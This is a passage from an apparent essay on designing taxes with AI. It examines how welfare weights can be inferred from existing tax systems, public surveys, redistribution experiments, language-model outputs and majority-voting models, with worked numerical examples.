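*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a similar problem in a network of simulated players, each at the centre of a local pool. It examines whether a planner can sustain cooperation by dividing up these pools without controlling anyone's choices.

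### Majorities and the people they outvote

The 2022 team acknowledges that a planner trained on votes may favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They think the danger is smaller in their game because disadvantaged players outnumber advantaged ones. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, and these would be further welfare weights.

The head player had some protection even without enough votes, because she could stop contributing. When she did, the planner trained on "rational" players lost votes. A surgeon has a similar defence against high taxes because she can see fewer patients. But a small group of people too ill to work has too few votes to protect itself and no contributions to withhold.

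Majority opinion can also hide such a group's views. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked 987 Americans whether they would accept an AI program making welfare decisions if it were faster than a public servant but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points less accuracy for each week saved. Benefit claimants, who made up a fifth of the sample, were more averse to the AI than the other respondents.

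Players in the 2022 experiment did not know whether a person or a machine had designed the rule, and Koster and colleagues say that knowing might have changed their votes. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, studied whether people prefer a human or an algorithm to redistribute earnings. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), people may prefer the algorithm even for moral decisions like redistribution. Participants accepted decisions that followed some principle of fairness, even one they did not share, but reacted strongly against decisions that followed none.

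Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name Democratic AI. They see the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also needs political leaders, organisations that speak for different groups, and debate in which people can change their minds. The planner takes the players' preferences as given. Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support government by AI and that elected representatives should decide which policies to adopt.

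In *Deep mechanism design*, a review that shares several authors with the original experiment, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) accept that training on votes is only a limited version of democracy. They add that people who know their behaviour will train the planner may act strategically to influence it. High earners in a tax trial, for example, could work less for a year so that the planner learns to avoid high rates. They conclude that rules designed this way are not ready for use in the real world.

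### What the game leaves out of taxation

The planner in the game sees everyone's endowment. The liberal egalitarian rule and the learned rule both need this information because they depend on the fraction of their endowment that players contribute. The closest equivalent to an endowment in a tax system would be a person's earning power, which the government in Mirrlees's model cannot see.

Contributing in the game takes coins but no effort, and every player has at least 2 coins to give. A player who gives nothing keeps her coins even if the rule returns nothing to her. A person who earns nothing may be ill or caring for a child, and may have no other money. Applying the learned threshold to her would punish her for something she did not choose. The vote model also cannot give her a weight, because that would mean dividing by her endowment of zero.

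The computer also assigned the endowments at random. Someone who would redistribute randomly assigned coins may object to redistributing a surgeon's pay, and we cannot tell from the experiment how many people feel this way. The players were recruited online from Britain and the United States and could earn at most £8.

Before voting, the players had also tried each rule for ten rounds. A country cannot try two tax codes on the same people under the same conditions, so its voters must rely on descriptions and forecasts. Koster and colleagues note that people who have read about their options sometimes choose differently from people who have experienced them.

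## The welfare weights implied by existing tax systems

Economists can use the inverse-optimum method to work out which welfare weights would make an existing tax system the best one. An AI tax designer could copy those weights, and then nobody would have to choose new ones.

### Solving the formula backwards

The formula for the best marginal rate turns G, the average welfare weight of everyone above a given income, into a tax rate. The inverse-optimum method starts from the actual rate and solves for G:

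G = 1 − a × e × T' / (1 − T').

The analyst takes the marginal rate T' from the tax code, *a* from the income distribution and the elasticity e from studies of behaviour. With an *a* of 1.5, an elasticity of 0.25 and a top rate of 50 percent, the weight on top earners is 1 − 0.375, or 0.625. At that rate, for each extra dollar the government tried to collect from top earners, it would lose 37.5 cents in revenue, leaving 62.5 cents for everyone else. If the government knows this and leaves the rate alone, it is acting as if a dollar to a top earner were worth the same as 62.5 cents to the average person.

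The implied weight varies greatly with the elasticity. The table uses a tax rate of 50 percent and an *a* of 1.5 throughout. The last column gives the inequality aversion (η) that would lead a utilitarian to the same weight, if top earners have 20 times as much to spend as a person whose weight is 1.

| Elasticity | Implied weight on top earners | Matching η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.16 |
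| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.67 | 0 | none (same weight as maximin) |
| 1 | −0.5 | none |

The government seems to care little about inequality if the elasticity is 0.25, and a good deal if it is 0.5. If the elasticity is 1, revenue would peak at a rate of 40 percent, so cutting the rate from 50 percent would raise revenue and make top earners better off. A government would then keep the 50 percent rate only if it wanted top earners to have less.

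Lower down the scale, an analyst finds a group's weight by subtraction. Suppose the elasticity is 0.25, *a* is 1 at the 25th percentile and 2.5 at the median, and the marginal rates there are 20 and 40 percent. G is then 0.94 at the 25th percentile and 0.58 at the median. These values imply average weights of 1.19 for the poorest quarter and 1.65 for the next quarter. The government appears to care most about people just below the middle because it taxes heavily at the median and lightly at the 25th percentile. If the rate were 40 percent at both points, the weights would be 1.5 for the poorest quarter, 1.33 for the next and 0.58 for the top half.

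### France, and what a negative weight means

Ehtisham Ahmad and Nicholas Stern used this kind of reasoning on India's indirect taxes in 1984 and found that the implied weights on some people were negative. Bourguignon and Spadaro applied it to French income taxes and benefits in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (2008). Using a 1995 household survey and a computer model of the French rules, they added 5,000 francs to each household's yearly pay and calculated its marginal rate as the share lost to higher taxes and lower benefits. They then tried elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5, since French estimates were mostly low for men and higher for married women.

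Counting only income taxes and means-tested or similar benefits gave single workers positive weights that fell with income under both elasticities. Adding health insurance contributions, which rise with pay although everyone gets roughly the same cover, raised marginal rates by about 15 percentage points. The weights on the top 5 percent were then negative at an elasticity of 0.5. They turned negative once the elasticity passed about 0.35, compared with about 0.75 without the contributions. So the analyst has to decide what counts as redistribution before calculating any weights.

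A second version of the model let people choose whether to work at all, and sorted 1,028 single people into eleven income groups. The weight on the top tenth was 0.42 with an elasticity of 0.1 and −1.84 with an elasticity of 0.5. These sizes are doubtful, because applying the paper's own formula to the incomes and taxes printed for the top two groups gives 0.78 and −0.11. In both calculations, the weight is positive at the lower elasticity and negative at the higher one.

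The weight on the lowest-paid workers could also be negative. A single person who moved from benefits into the lowest-paid group earned 48,857 francs a year but gained only 23,919, so the state was better off by 24,939. Suppose that a tax cut raising the gain from work by 1 percent brings in one more worker for every hundred. For each existing worker, the cut costs the state 239 francs and the new workers bring in 249. A government that refuses this cut, even though it would raise revenue, is putting a weight slightly below zero (−0.04) on these workers. Bourguignon and Spadaro think single people are very unlikely to respond that strongly, though some mothers might.

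They offer three explanations for negative weights. The government may believe that people respond little to taxes, it may want some people to have less, or it may not be maximizing anything. They find the last two most likely and are not troubled by this, since tax schedules may come more from political forces and practical limits than from a single objective.

Even positive weights depend on an assumption about the distribution of earning power that nobody can check directly. Bourguignon and Spadaro cite a proof by Choné and Laroque (2005) that, for a given pattern of responses to tax, some distribution of earning power would always have led a maximin government to choose the observed tax schedule.

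Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, simulate giving 100 euros to the people in each percentile of the income distribution and calculate what this costs the state after people change how much they work. This avoids the formula and its restrictions on how people respond. If the cost is 130 euros for one group and 90 for another, the first group's weight must be 130/90 times the second's, or the state could increase weighted welfare by moving money between them.

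### Dutch parties and other countries

Bourguignon and Spadaro could not tell whether high French tax rates came from the government's values or from its beliefs about how people respond to taxes. Researchers can avoid this problem in the Netherlands, where an official forecasting agency, the CPB, calculates before each election how the main parties' programmes would affect the budget, jobs and incomes. The parties use its figures in debates, so researchers know which elasticities the politicians had available.

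Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, calculated the weights implied by four programmes from the 2002 election, from the Socialist Party on the left to the conservative-liberal VVD on the right. They used the incomes of 29,229 employees and the CPB's own estimates, including an elasticity of about 0.2. The left-wing parties put more weight on the poor and less on the rich than the right-wing parties did, but all four had three things in common:

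- The weights rose from the poor to the middle-income groups. Under the existing system, they rose up to about the 25th percentile and then stayed level until about the median.
- The weights on the highest incomes were close to zero, and slightly negative in the main calculation.
- The weights hardly differed from those of the existing tax system.

The first result held under every elasticity they tried, but the negative weights at the top would disappear with a lower elasticity. For the third result, their charts stop at 120,000 euros a year, so they leave out the 72 percent rate that the Socialist Party wanted above 213,358 euros. With the paper's formula and estimates, that rate would imply a weight of about −0.9, even before counting sales taxes.

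Jacobs and colleagues call these welfare weights political weights, because a party may favour people in the middle to win their votes. They conclude that Dutch democracy serves the middle class better than the poor or the rich, which fits theories in which the median voter decides policy.

*Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* compares 17 European countries with the United States, using elasticities estimated from the same data as the incomes. The weights passed the Pareto check, except for those on the working poor in countries that rely on traditional income support instead of benefits for people in work.

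The American pattern at the top differs from the Dutch one. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Nathan Hendren and Benjamin Lockwood found that American weights on top incomes have not been much lower than those on average incomes since Ronald Reagan's presidency. Lockwood and Matthew Weinzierl also applied the method to the United States for 1979 to 2010. With an *a* of 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.25, the federal top rate of 37 percent alone implies a weight of 0.78. Hendren's weights fall steadily with income, although American marginal rates also rise. Jacobs and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the income distribution, since the Netherlands has a much larger middle class. Two countries with identical tax rates can therefore have quite different implied weights.

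### Copying the weights into a designer

The best argument for giving the AI the weights implied by the existing tax system is that voters, parties and parliaments have shaped that system, whereas a programmer would choose a value such as η = 1 without consulting them. In the Netherlands, 92 percent of the measures in the 2012 coalition agreement had appeared in election programmes, so voters could read most of the government's plans in advance.

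A designer that copies the weights implied by an existing tax system and uses the same elasticity will recommend that same system. For example, a weight of 0.625 and an elasticity of 0.25 give a top rate of 50 percent again. The weights are useful only when something else changes, such as the income distribution or the evidence on how people respond to taxes.

Mistaken beliefs then become a serious problem, because an analyst who assumes that governments were right about behaviour always finds that the present rate is the best one. Suppose ministers chose the 50 percent rate because they thought the elasticity was 0.5, so their weight on top earners was 0.25, but the true elasticity is 0.25. An analyst who assumes that the ministers knew this will calculate a weight of 0.625, and the designer will keep the rate at 50 percent. With the ministers' actual weight, it would raise the rate to 67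 percent. If the ministers had instead thought the elasticity was 0.25 when it was 0.5, the designer should cut the rate to 33 percent, but the analyst's weight would again keep it at 50 percent.

The implied weights also reflect lobbying. If top earners persuade parliament to cut their rate from 50 to 40 percent, their implied weight rises from 0.625 to 0.75. A designer that copied the new weight would value their dollars more in later decisions, for example when it chose who should pay for a new hospital.

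A tax system may persist because people agree with it or because it is hard to change, and the welfare weights it implies are the same in either case. Dutch marginal rates barely changed between 2001 and 2011, although the country had five general elections and six governments. Most people may have been content with the rates, or each proposed change may have had opponents strong enough to stop it.

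The weights also do not show why a government values people as it does. A weight of 0.625 on top earners fits a utilitarian with an η of 0.16, but it also fits a government that thinks people deserve to keep part of what they earn. If top earners' spending doubled and everyone else's stayed the same, the utilitarian's weight would fall to 0.56, while the other government might leave its weight unchanged. A designer that has only the weight of 0.625 cannot know whether to lower it in that case.

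An AI system that copied negative weights from an existing tax system would reject some reforms that help everyone, so copying them directly is indefensible. A programmer can replace negative weights with zero, or test the tax system for Pareto efficiency first, but either approach means correcting the political outcome by an outside standard.

Even without these problems, the fact that a government has certain weights would not show that it should have them. If only landowners could vote, the tax code would probably favour landowners, and so would any designer that copied its weights. Someone who wants to copy a democracy's weights must also argue that its decisions deserve respect because of how it made them. That is a reasonable claim about tax laws, but parliaments do not vote on the weights those laws imply, and few of their members have ever seen them.

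Bourguignon and Spadaro more modestly suggest calculating the weights before and after a proposed reform to show whom it favours. A ministry could do the same with an AI designer's proposal. If the present system gives top earners a weight of 0.625 and the proposal gives them a weight near zero, as the objective of equality times productivity does, people can see the difference and argue about it before the law changes.

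### The pandemic model

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021), from the same Salesforce team as *The AI Economist*, takes its planner's objective from past policy, though the planner does not set taxes. The paper simulates the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. choose how strict their restrictions should be, and the federal government chooses how much money to send to citizens.

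Each government maximised αH + (1 − α)E, where H is a health score based on deaths, E is an economic score based on output, and α is the priority it gave to health. Trott and colleagues set the scales so that the loosest possible restrictions gave an H of 0 and an E of 1, and the strictest gave the reverse. To find α, they simulated each government's real restrictions from March to December 2020 and recorded the two scores. They then drew a curve, E = (1 − H)^x, through the point given by those scores and the two extremes, and treated it as the Pareto frontier. The inferred α is the value that makes the government's real choice the best point on the curve.

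Suppose a state's real policy scored 0.6 on health and 0.7 on the economy. The curve passes through this point if x is 0.39. Near it, raising the health score by 0.01 lowers the economic score by about 0.0068. A government that chooses this point must value those two changes equally, which implies an α of about 0.41. But no α would fit a policy that scored 0.4 on health and 0.5 on the economy, since that is the compromise that no weighted sum selected in the earlier example of three policies.

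The method assumes that governments could not have done better by their own priorities, but in Trott and colleagues' simulation they could have. Under the inferred values of α, the trained policies scored 4.7 percent higher than the real ones at the federal level, and higher in 33 of the 51 states and districts. The inferred α may therefore partly reflect governments' mistakes. Governments also had less information than the simulation used, because the team fitted it to data from later in 2020, which nobody had in March.

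Spending depended heavily on α. With the inferred priorities, the trained federal planner paid out 35 billion dollars on average, compared with 630 billion in reality. When the team quadrupled the federal government's ratio of α to 1 − α, the planner paid out 4.4 trillion. Trott and colleagues say they inferred priorities to make comparison with real policies easier, and that anyone who uses such a system in future should specify the priorities first.

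## What surveys and experiments show about public views on redistribution

A designer could ask the public about its priorities instead of inferring them from past policy. Economists have studied these priorities by describing families and asking people which deserves help, and by letting people move real money between strangers.

### Which family deserves the tax break

In December 2012, Saez and Stantcheva surveyed about 1,100 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk (*Online Appendix for "Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory"*). Respondents compared two imaginary families or individuals and said which one more deserved a $1,000 tax break, or that both deserved it equally.

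| First | Second | First deserves it more | Equal | Second deserves it more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 50,000, pays 15,000 in tax | Earns 40,000, pays 5,000 | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Earns 50,000, pays 10,000 | Earns 40,000, pays 10,000 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Loves spending money | Frugal, same income and tax | 4% | 74% | 22% |
| Works 60 hours a week at 10 dollars | Works 20 hours a week at 30 dollars | 43% | 54% | 3% |

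In the first pair, both families keep 35,000 dollars, so a utilitarian who assumes that everyone has the same tastes would call them equal. Most respondents favoured the family that had paid more tax. In the second pair, a libertarian would call the families equal, but most respondents favoured the one with less to spend. In the third pair, a utilitarian should help the woman who gets more pleasure from spending, but almost nobody agreed. The fourth pair tests the idea behind the fair income tax, that long hours at a low wage make a person more deserving. Many respondents accepted it, but a small majority thought hours made no difference.

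Respondents also ranked four women who each lived on 15,000 dollars a year in benefits. A disabled woman who could not work was ranked first by 58 percent, and an unemployed woman looking for a job by 37 percent. Fewer than 3 percent chose either of the two who were not looking for work. Saez and Stantcheva's weights on "free loaders" therefore reflect a common view.

To measure how people mix the two principles, Saez and Stantcheva showed each respondent five random pairs from a list of 35 families with incomes from $10,000 to $1 million. They then estimated k, the weight people give a dollar of tax paid relative to a dollar of spending. It came to 0.37, which implies a marginal tax rate of 73 percent if taxes don't change how much people work. The result depends partly on which families are on the list. When they left out the families with $1 million, k rose to 0.58 and the rate fell to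 63 percent.

Liberals' answers implied a rate of 85 percent and conservatives' answers 57 percent. Liberals gave about twice as many answers as conservatives, which pulls the overall figure up. A planner also couldn't use k as a score, because Sher showed that weights that depend on tax paid are inconsistent.

### Moving real money between strangers

Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, asked about 4,000 Americans to make transfers between people with real incomes from 8,000 to 500,000 dollars after tax. Each recipient started with a bonus of 1,500 dollars. A participant might choose between these two transfers:

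- Take 500 dollars from the richer person and give 500 to the poorer one.
- Take 1,375 from the richer person and give 625 to the poorer one.

The second option takes 875 dollars more from the richer person and gives the poorer one 125 more. Someone who finds the two options equally good values a dollar for the richer person 125/875, or 0.14, times as much as a dollar for the poorer one. Each participant made four such choices for each of six pairs, and the computer picked each question based on the previous answer. In all but one version of the experiment, the researchers carried out one choice made by a randomly drawn participant.

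On average, the weights fell with income at a rate that matches an inequality aversion (η) of 0.34. At that rate, a dollar to someone with twice as much to spend counts for 2^(−0.34), or about 79 cents to the poorer person. Capozza and Srinivasan give 66 cents, which would require an η of 0.6. About 65 percent of participants gave more weight to poorer people, and 35 percent to richer ones. Republicans and people with above-median incomes favoured the poor less strongly, though Republicans still favoured them on average.

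The public's welfare weights in this experiment fall three to six times as steeply with income as the ones implied by the American income tax, and would justify marginal rates 13 to 25 percentage points above the current ones. But they are flatter than the η of 1 that many economists assume, so they support less redistribution than a typical optimal tax paper recommends.

Capozza and Srinivasan calculate that 44 to 58 percent of the gap between the public's weights and those implied by the tax code could arise because politicians listen more to the rich. *Revealed Preference for Redistribution and the Role of Government*, by Rodemeier and Sun, offers another explanation. Their study also had Americans make transfers with real money, and found strong concern for the poor among supporters of all parties. Yet people vote for less progressive policies than their transfers imply, which Rodemeier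 and Sun attribute to a dislike of redistribution by the government. Many participants preferred to give a poor family less if the Treasury also got less. A choice of this kind would be to give the family 1,000 dollars rather than give it 1,100 while the Treasury gets 900.

Liberals mostly worried that the government would misuse the money, while conservatives objected to taxation as coercion. An AI tax designer should treat these objections differently. It could estimate waste and include it in the calculation, as it does the elasticity, but the objection to coercion is a moral claim about rights, which a welfare weight cannot express.

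### Priority for people who are less satisfied

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, tried to measure only the moral part of η, the priority that worse-off people deserve. In August 2025 they had the polling company YouGov ask a representative sample of 2,068 British adults how much each higher step in life satisfaction is worth, if raising someone from 2 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 is worth 100.

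The median answers fell from 83 for the step in satisfaction from 3 to 4, to 72 for 5 to 6, 60 for 7 to 8, and 49 for 9 to 10. Layard and Oparina summarise them by treating the value of one more point as inversely proportional to a person's satisfaction raised to the power of 0.48.

If the cleaner rates her life at 6 and the surgeon rates hers at 8, an extra point for the cleaner counts (8/6)^0.48, or 1.15, times as much as one for the surgeon. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, a dollar also raises the cleaner's satisfaction eight times as much, so her dollar counts 9.2 times as much as the surgeon's instead of 8 times. The moral priority adds little here because their scores are close. It nearly doubles the weight for someone at 2 compared with someone at 8.

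Layard and Oparina assume that a point on the satisfaction scale means the same for everyone, and cite evidence that people use the scale in a fairly regular way.

### Luck, merit and trust in government

A designer can also use people's reasons to decide what should change the weights. The economist Matthew Weinzierl reported in 2014 that most of the Americans he surveyed rejected utilitarian conclusions about taxes and preferred policies based at least partly on equal sacrifice, under which everyone gives up the same amount of utility. In a 2017 study he found that many respondents did not want to equalise incomes completely even when the differences came from pure luck. Those who resisted most were also more likely to think that people should pay for the benefits they get from the state. Saez and Stantcheva's luck weights would redistribute all income due to luck, which is more than many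 of these respondents wanted.

Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden compared Americans with Norwegians in 2020. Participants divided earnings between two workers when a lottery had decided who earned the money, when the better worker had earned it, and when redistribution used up part of it. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians because they had different ideas of what is fair, while both groups cared about waste to a similar degree. Capozza and Srinivasan report that about 30 percent of the Americans were libertarians, close to the 35 percent in their own experiment who gave richer people more weight. In later work covering 60 countries and more than 65,000 people, Almås and her colleagues found that the source of an inequality matters much more to people than the cost of reducing it. But ideas of fairness differ between countries, so weights from an American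 survey may not suit Norway.

When people choose a tax they will also pay, their choices reflect both fairness and self-interest. *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (Durante, Putterman and van der Weele, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment that estimated how much each motive contributes. The experiment varied whether people earned their incomes or received them arbitrarily, how much money the tax wasted, and whether the person choosing the tax had a stake in the outcome.

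Stefanie Stantcheva's 2021 study of how Americans reason about taxes found a similar pattern to the 60-country study. Support for progressive taxes was correlated with views about who gains, what is fair and whether the government can be trusted, and only weakly with beliefs about harm to the economy. In her experiment, a short teaching video on how taxes affect different income groups raised support for progressive taxes, while one on economic costs alone made no difference. Most of the theory in this field concerns the balance between equality and lost output, but the public seems to argue mainly about fairness, who gains and trust in government.

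Facts about inequality alone rarely change people's views on taxes. In a 2015 study, Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues, including Saez and Stantcheva, told a random half of their respondents how unequal American incomes had become. The information made people much more worried about inequality but hardly changed the taxes they wanted. The exception was the estate tax, a tax on inheritances, for which support more than doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

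*Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, reaches a similar conclusion about later experiments. It adds that information about inequality lowers trust in government, but that restoring trust does not raise demand for redistribution. It also finds mixed evidence for the old idea that poor people oppose high taxes because they expect to become rich.

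### Why the answers change

Capozza and Srinivasan ran eight versions of their experiment to test whether small design changes would affect the weights. The last column of the table gives the best top tax rate under each η, using the same assumptions as the earlier table on the curvature of utility.

| Version | η | Top rate |
|---|---|---|
| All eight versions | 0.34 | 63% |
| The richer person loses money | 0.37 | 64% |
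| Same outcomes, described as gains for both | 0.51 | 68% |
| The richer person loses money, and every pair includes someone with 500,000 dollars instead of 70,000 | 0.10 | 41% |
| Real money | 0.53 | 68% |
| Imaginary money | 0.76 | 71% |
| The chooser cannot be a recipient | 0.07 | 34% |
| The chooser may be a recipient | 0.46 | 67% |

The top rate ranges from 34 to 71 percent across versions that all ask about the same kind of transfer, partly because of the method. In the design where every pair includes the person with 500,000 dollars, even someone who always picks the most redistributive option has an η of only 0.57, compared with 2.25 in the other design.

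People who might receive the money favoured the poor more, probably because most participants had modest incomes and self-interest led them to give extra weight to people who earned about as much as they did. Self-interest would presumably make high earners, such as surgeons, favour the poor less.

*Reference points, loss aversion, and redistribution*, published by Equitable Growth, summarises an argument by Jimmy Charité, Raymond Fisman and Kuziemko that fits this difference between losses and gains. They argue that people feel a loss more than a gain of the same size, so voters may hesitate to take money that others are used to having. If so, the weights depend on the tax system already in place, and a designer who surveys the public again after a reform may get different weights because people have got used to the new system.

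Answers also depend on whether people judge one transfer or a whole society. Layard and Oparina report that studies of single transfers usually find an η for income between 0.1 and 0.5, while studies that ask people to choose between societies find values from 1 to over 3. Suppose half the people in a country have 30,000 dollars and half have 90,000. A respondent may say she would rather live in a country where everyone has 50,000, although the average is 10,000 lower. That answer implies an η above about 1.25. She may also refuse to take 1,000 dollars from one of the richer people if only 500 reaches a poorer one, which implies an η below 0.63, so no single value fits both answers.

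A respondent may consider different things when she answers the two questions. When she chooses between countries, she may imagine her own risk of ending up poor, and she may value living among equals. When she judges the transfer, she sees one person lose 1,000 dollars. Saez and Stantcheva's test of small reforms requires judgments about transfers, whereas a planner that compares entire tax systems seems to need choices between countries. Using the choices between countries instead would raise the top rate in the table's example from between 41 and 67 percent to about 72 percent.

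Some respondents don't understand the question. In Layard and Oparina's survey, a third of people gave it one of the two lowest marks for making sense. Those who said it made no sense at all showed an aversion to inequality of −0.10, while the groups who found it clearest were above 0.6. The overall figure of 0.48 therefore probably understates the public's aversion to inequality. But excluding confused respondents would remove a large part of the public, and they may differ from everyone else in other ways.

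How the question is asked makes an even larger difference. Layard and Oparina's median respondents gave a gain for very satisfied people more than half the weight of the same gain for very dissatisfied people. In a 2026 study by Crispin Cooper and colleagues, 300 British adults chose between gambles over life satisfaction, and the corresponding weight was between 2 and 12 percent.

Researchers also know little about whether the same person would give the same answer a month later. In May 2025, Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) registered a plan, *Who Should Get Money?*, to ask 2,000 Americans their questions and repeat them four weeks later. Some participants would also have to confirm the final incomes each choice produces before continuing, which should show how many answers are mistakes.

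### Asking a language model

A ministry might skip the survey and let a language model set taxes, as Wang and colleagues did in a simulation in *TaxAgent*. The model's leanings would then act as welfare weights that nobody chose, but the inverse-optimum method can show what those weights are. When the model raised the top American rate from 37 to 45 percent, the implied weight on top earners fell from 0.78 to 0.69, assuming an *a* of 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.25. Capozza and Srinivasan's average participant would give someone with 20 times as much to spend a weight of 0.36, so the model's weight was closer to the one implied by existing law than to the public's. But this comparison uses one moment in one simulation, and the implied weights would change with the elasticity.

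In 2025, Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna asked several language models to divide goods and money, and compared the results with human choices. The models often chose differently from people and did not use the money to even out the shares. Some did much better when they picked from a list of divisions than when they wrote their own. A model's apparent weights therefore depend on how the question is posed, as people's do.

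Two studies from 2023 compared language models with opinion polls on a wide range of subjects. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated Americans. Esin Durmus and colleagues asked a model questions from international surveys and found that its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Those models are several generations old, and the studies compared opinions in general, not welfare weights, so they don't establish that any current model matches any country's public on redistribution.

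A ministry could check this by presenting Capozza and Srinivasan's six pairs to the model and to a representative sample of its citizens. It would have to repeat the check with every new version of the model, because an update could change the country's welfare weights without any vote or announcement. It would also need to compare the spread of answers, because a model could match the average answer without reflecting how much citizens disagree.

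### How a designer could use the answers

Surveys are most useful for ruling out objectives for the system. Few people accept that a person who gets more enjoyment from spending deserves more money, or that only tax paid matters. The American experiments also give fairly good evidence about whether the public wants more or less redistribution. In Capozza and Srinivasan's second wave, 67 percent of participants said they wanted more redistribution than the present system provides. About the same share made transfers that favoured the poor.

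Survey results are much weaker as a source of one exact number. A designer could calculate the best tax schedule for η values of 0.07, 0.34 and 0.76, show all three with the survey version that produced each value, and check which recommendations hold across the range. Under the table's assumptions, for example, a top rate of 30 percent is too low under every version, while a 60 percent rate is too low under some and too high under others.

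Someone also has to decide how to combine people's answers. Layard and Oparina use the median, which gives an estimate of 0.48, because they think the median voter's view should decide. Using averages gives 0.62. In Capozza and Srinivasan's experiment, a third of people favoured the rich, so the average η of 0.34 is a compromise that many participants would reject. Some people would also exaggerate if they knew that their answers would set their taxes, and the researchers could not observe this in a study with no effect on policy.

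Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, argues that economists should write social welfare functions that express the variety of people's actual preferences, which he thinks would clarify disagreements about equity without necessarily ending them. Hammitt (2026) concludes that someone has to choose the weights by judgment because nobody can compare people's well-being objectively. The two positions are compatible. A designer can use a survey to learn how thousands of people make that judgment, but still needs a reason to follow them. Even if a survey accurately found that most respondents gave no weight to people on welfare who are not looking for work, those people could still object that this was unfair.

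## Voting on how progressive taxes should be

An election has two advantages over a survey. Voters know that the result will change their own taxes, and the law settles in advance how to count their votes. Economists have worked out which taxes a majority would choose if people voted in their own financial interest, and we can compare those predictions with how people have voted.

### One flat rate and equal grants

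In the simplest model, the state taxes all earnings at a flat rate and pays everyone an equal grant out of the revenue. Thomas Romer studied voting over such a tax in 1975 and Kevin Roberts in 1977. Meltzer and Richard used the model in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981) to explain why taxes had grown.

Suppose incomes average 60,000 dollars, the median earner makes 45,000, and the elasticity is 0.25. The rate is 40 percent, and voters are considering 41. The median earner would pay 450 dollars more. The state would collect 600 more per person if nobody worked less, but incomes fall by 250 on average and the state loses 40 percent of that. The grant therefore rises by 500, and she is 50 better off. With the same incomes and a rate of 50 percent, one more point would still cost her 450, but the grant would also rise by only 450, so she wants to stop there. (Incomes would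 be lower at the higher rate, but by the same proportion for everyone, which doesn't change where she stops.)

If q is a voter's income divided by the mean income and t is the flat rate, her favourite rate satisfies

t / (1 − t) = (1 − q) / e.

For the median earner q is 0.75, so the right side is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1 and t is 50 percent. Other voters want other rates:

| Voter's income | Favourite flat rate |
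|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 30,000 | 67% |
| 45,000 (median) | 50% |
| 55,000 | 25% |
| 60,000 or more | 0% |

A person with no income wants the tax rate that a maximin designer would choose, because she lives on the grant. Anyone with income above the mean pays more in extra tax than she gets back, so she wants no redistribution.

A rate of 50 percent beats every other rate in a majority vote. A higher rate gives everyone the same increase in the grant but costs richer people more, so if the median earner rejects an increase, everyone richer does too, and if she rejects a cut, everyone poorer does too. Roberts showed that this argument holds whenever taxes don't change the order of people's incomes, even if preferences are not single-peaked. Meltzer and Richard point out that nearly everyone may still complain about the result, since only the median earner gets the rate she wants.

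### Voting over a whole schedule

Real tax systems have many rates, so a schedule can tax the middle to benefit the rich and the poor as easily as it can tax the top to benefit everyone else. Majority votes can then cycle, as they did over the three splits of 100 dollars. De Donder and Hindriks (2000) allow only quadratic taxes, which have two free numbers instead of one, and still find no schedule that beats all the others when people can change how much they earn.

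Economists get a prediction back by limiting which schedules can be proposed or how parties choose them. Francisco Marhuenda and Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín compared two kinds of schedule in 1995, one with marginal rates that rise with income and one with rates that fall. Take three groups of equal size that earn 20,000, 45,000 and 115,000 dollars, and two taxes that raise the same revenue:

| | Earns 20,000 | Earns 45,000 | Earns 115,000 |
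|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the first 40,000, then 50% | 0 | 2,500 | 37,500 |
| 32% on the first 40,000, then 10% | 6,400 | 13,300 | 20,300 |

Two of the three groups prefer the rising rates. A majority will prefer them whenever the median income is below the mean and the rising schedule treats the poorest person no worse than the other schedule does. The extra tax under the rising schedule grows faster and faster with income, so a person on the mean income pays less than the average extra tax, which is zero because both schedules raise the same amount. Nobody below the mean pays more, and most people are below the mean. The theorem assumes that incomes are fixed, and it doesn't identify which of the many progressive schedules would win.

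Craig Brett and John Weymark instead let people vote only on the schedules that some selfish citizen would choose if she could dictate taxes. According to *Politically Feasible Reforms of Non-Linear Tax Systems* (Bierbrauer and Boyer, 2018), the median earner's schedule then beats the others. She wants the highest possible revenue from everyone above her, because she pays none of it and shares in the grant. With the values of *a* used earlier and an elasticity of 0.25, that means marginal rates of 61.5 percent just above the median and 66.7 percent at the top, the same as under maximin. Below the median she prefers very low or negative rates, the opposite of maximin, because a higher rate on low earnings would raise her own tax bill and share the money with people poorer than she is. Her schedule therefore favors middle earners at the expense of both the rich and the poor.

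This restriction is severe because, as Bierbrauer and Boyer note, it excludes the utilitarian tax schedule from the vote. John Roemer, whose theory of equality of opportunity appeared earlier, objects to an older model for the same reason.

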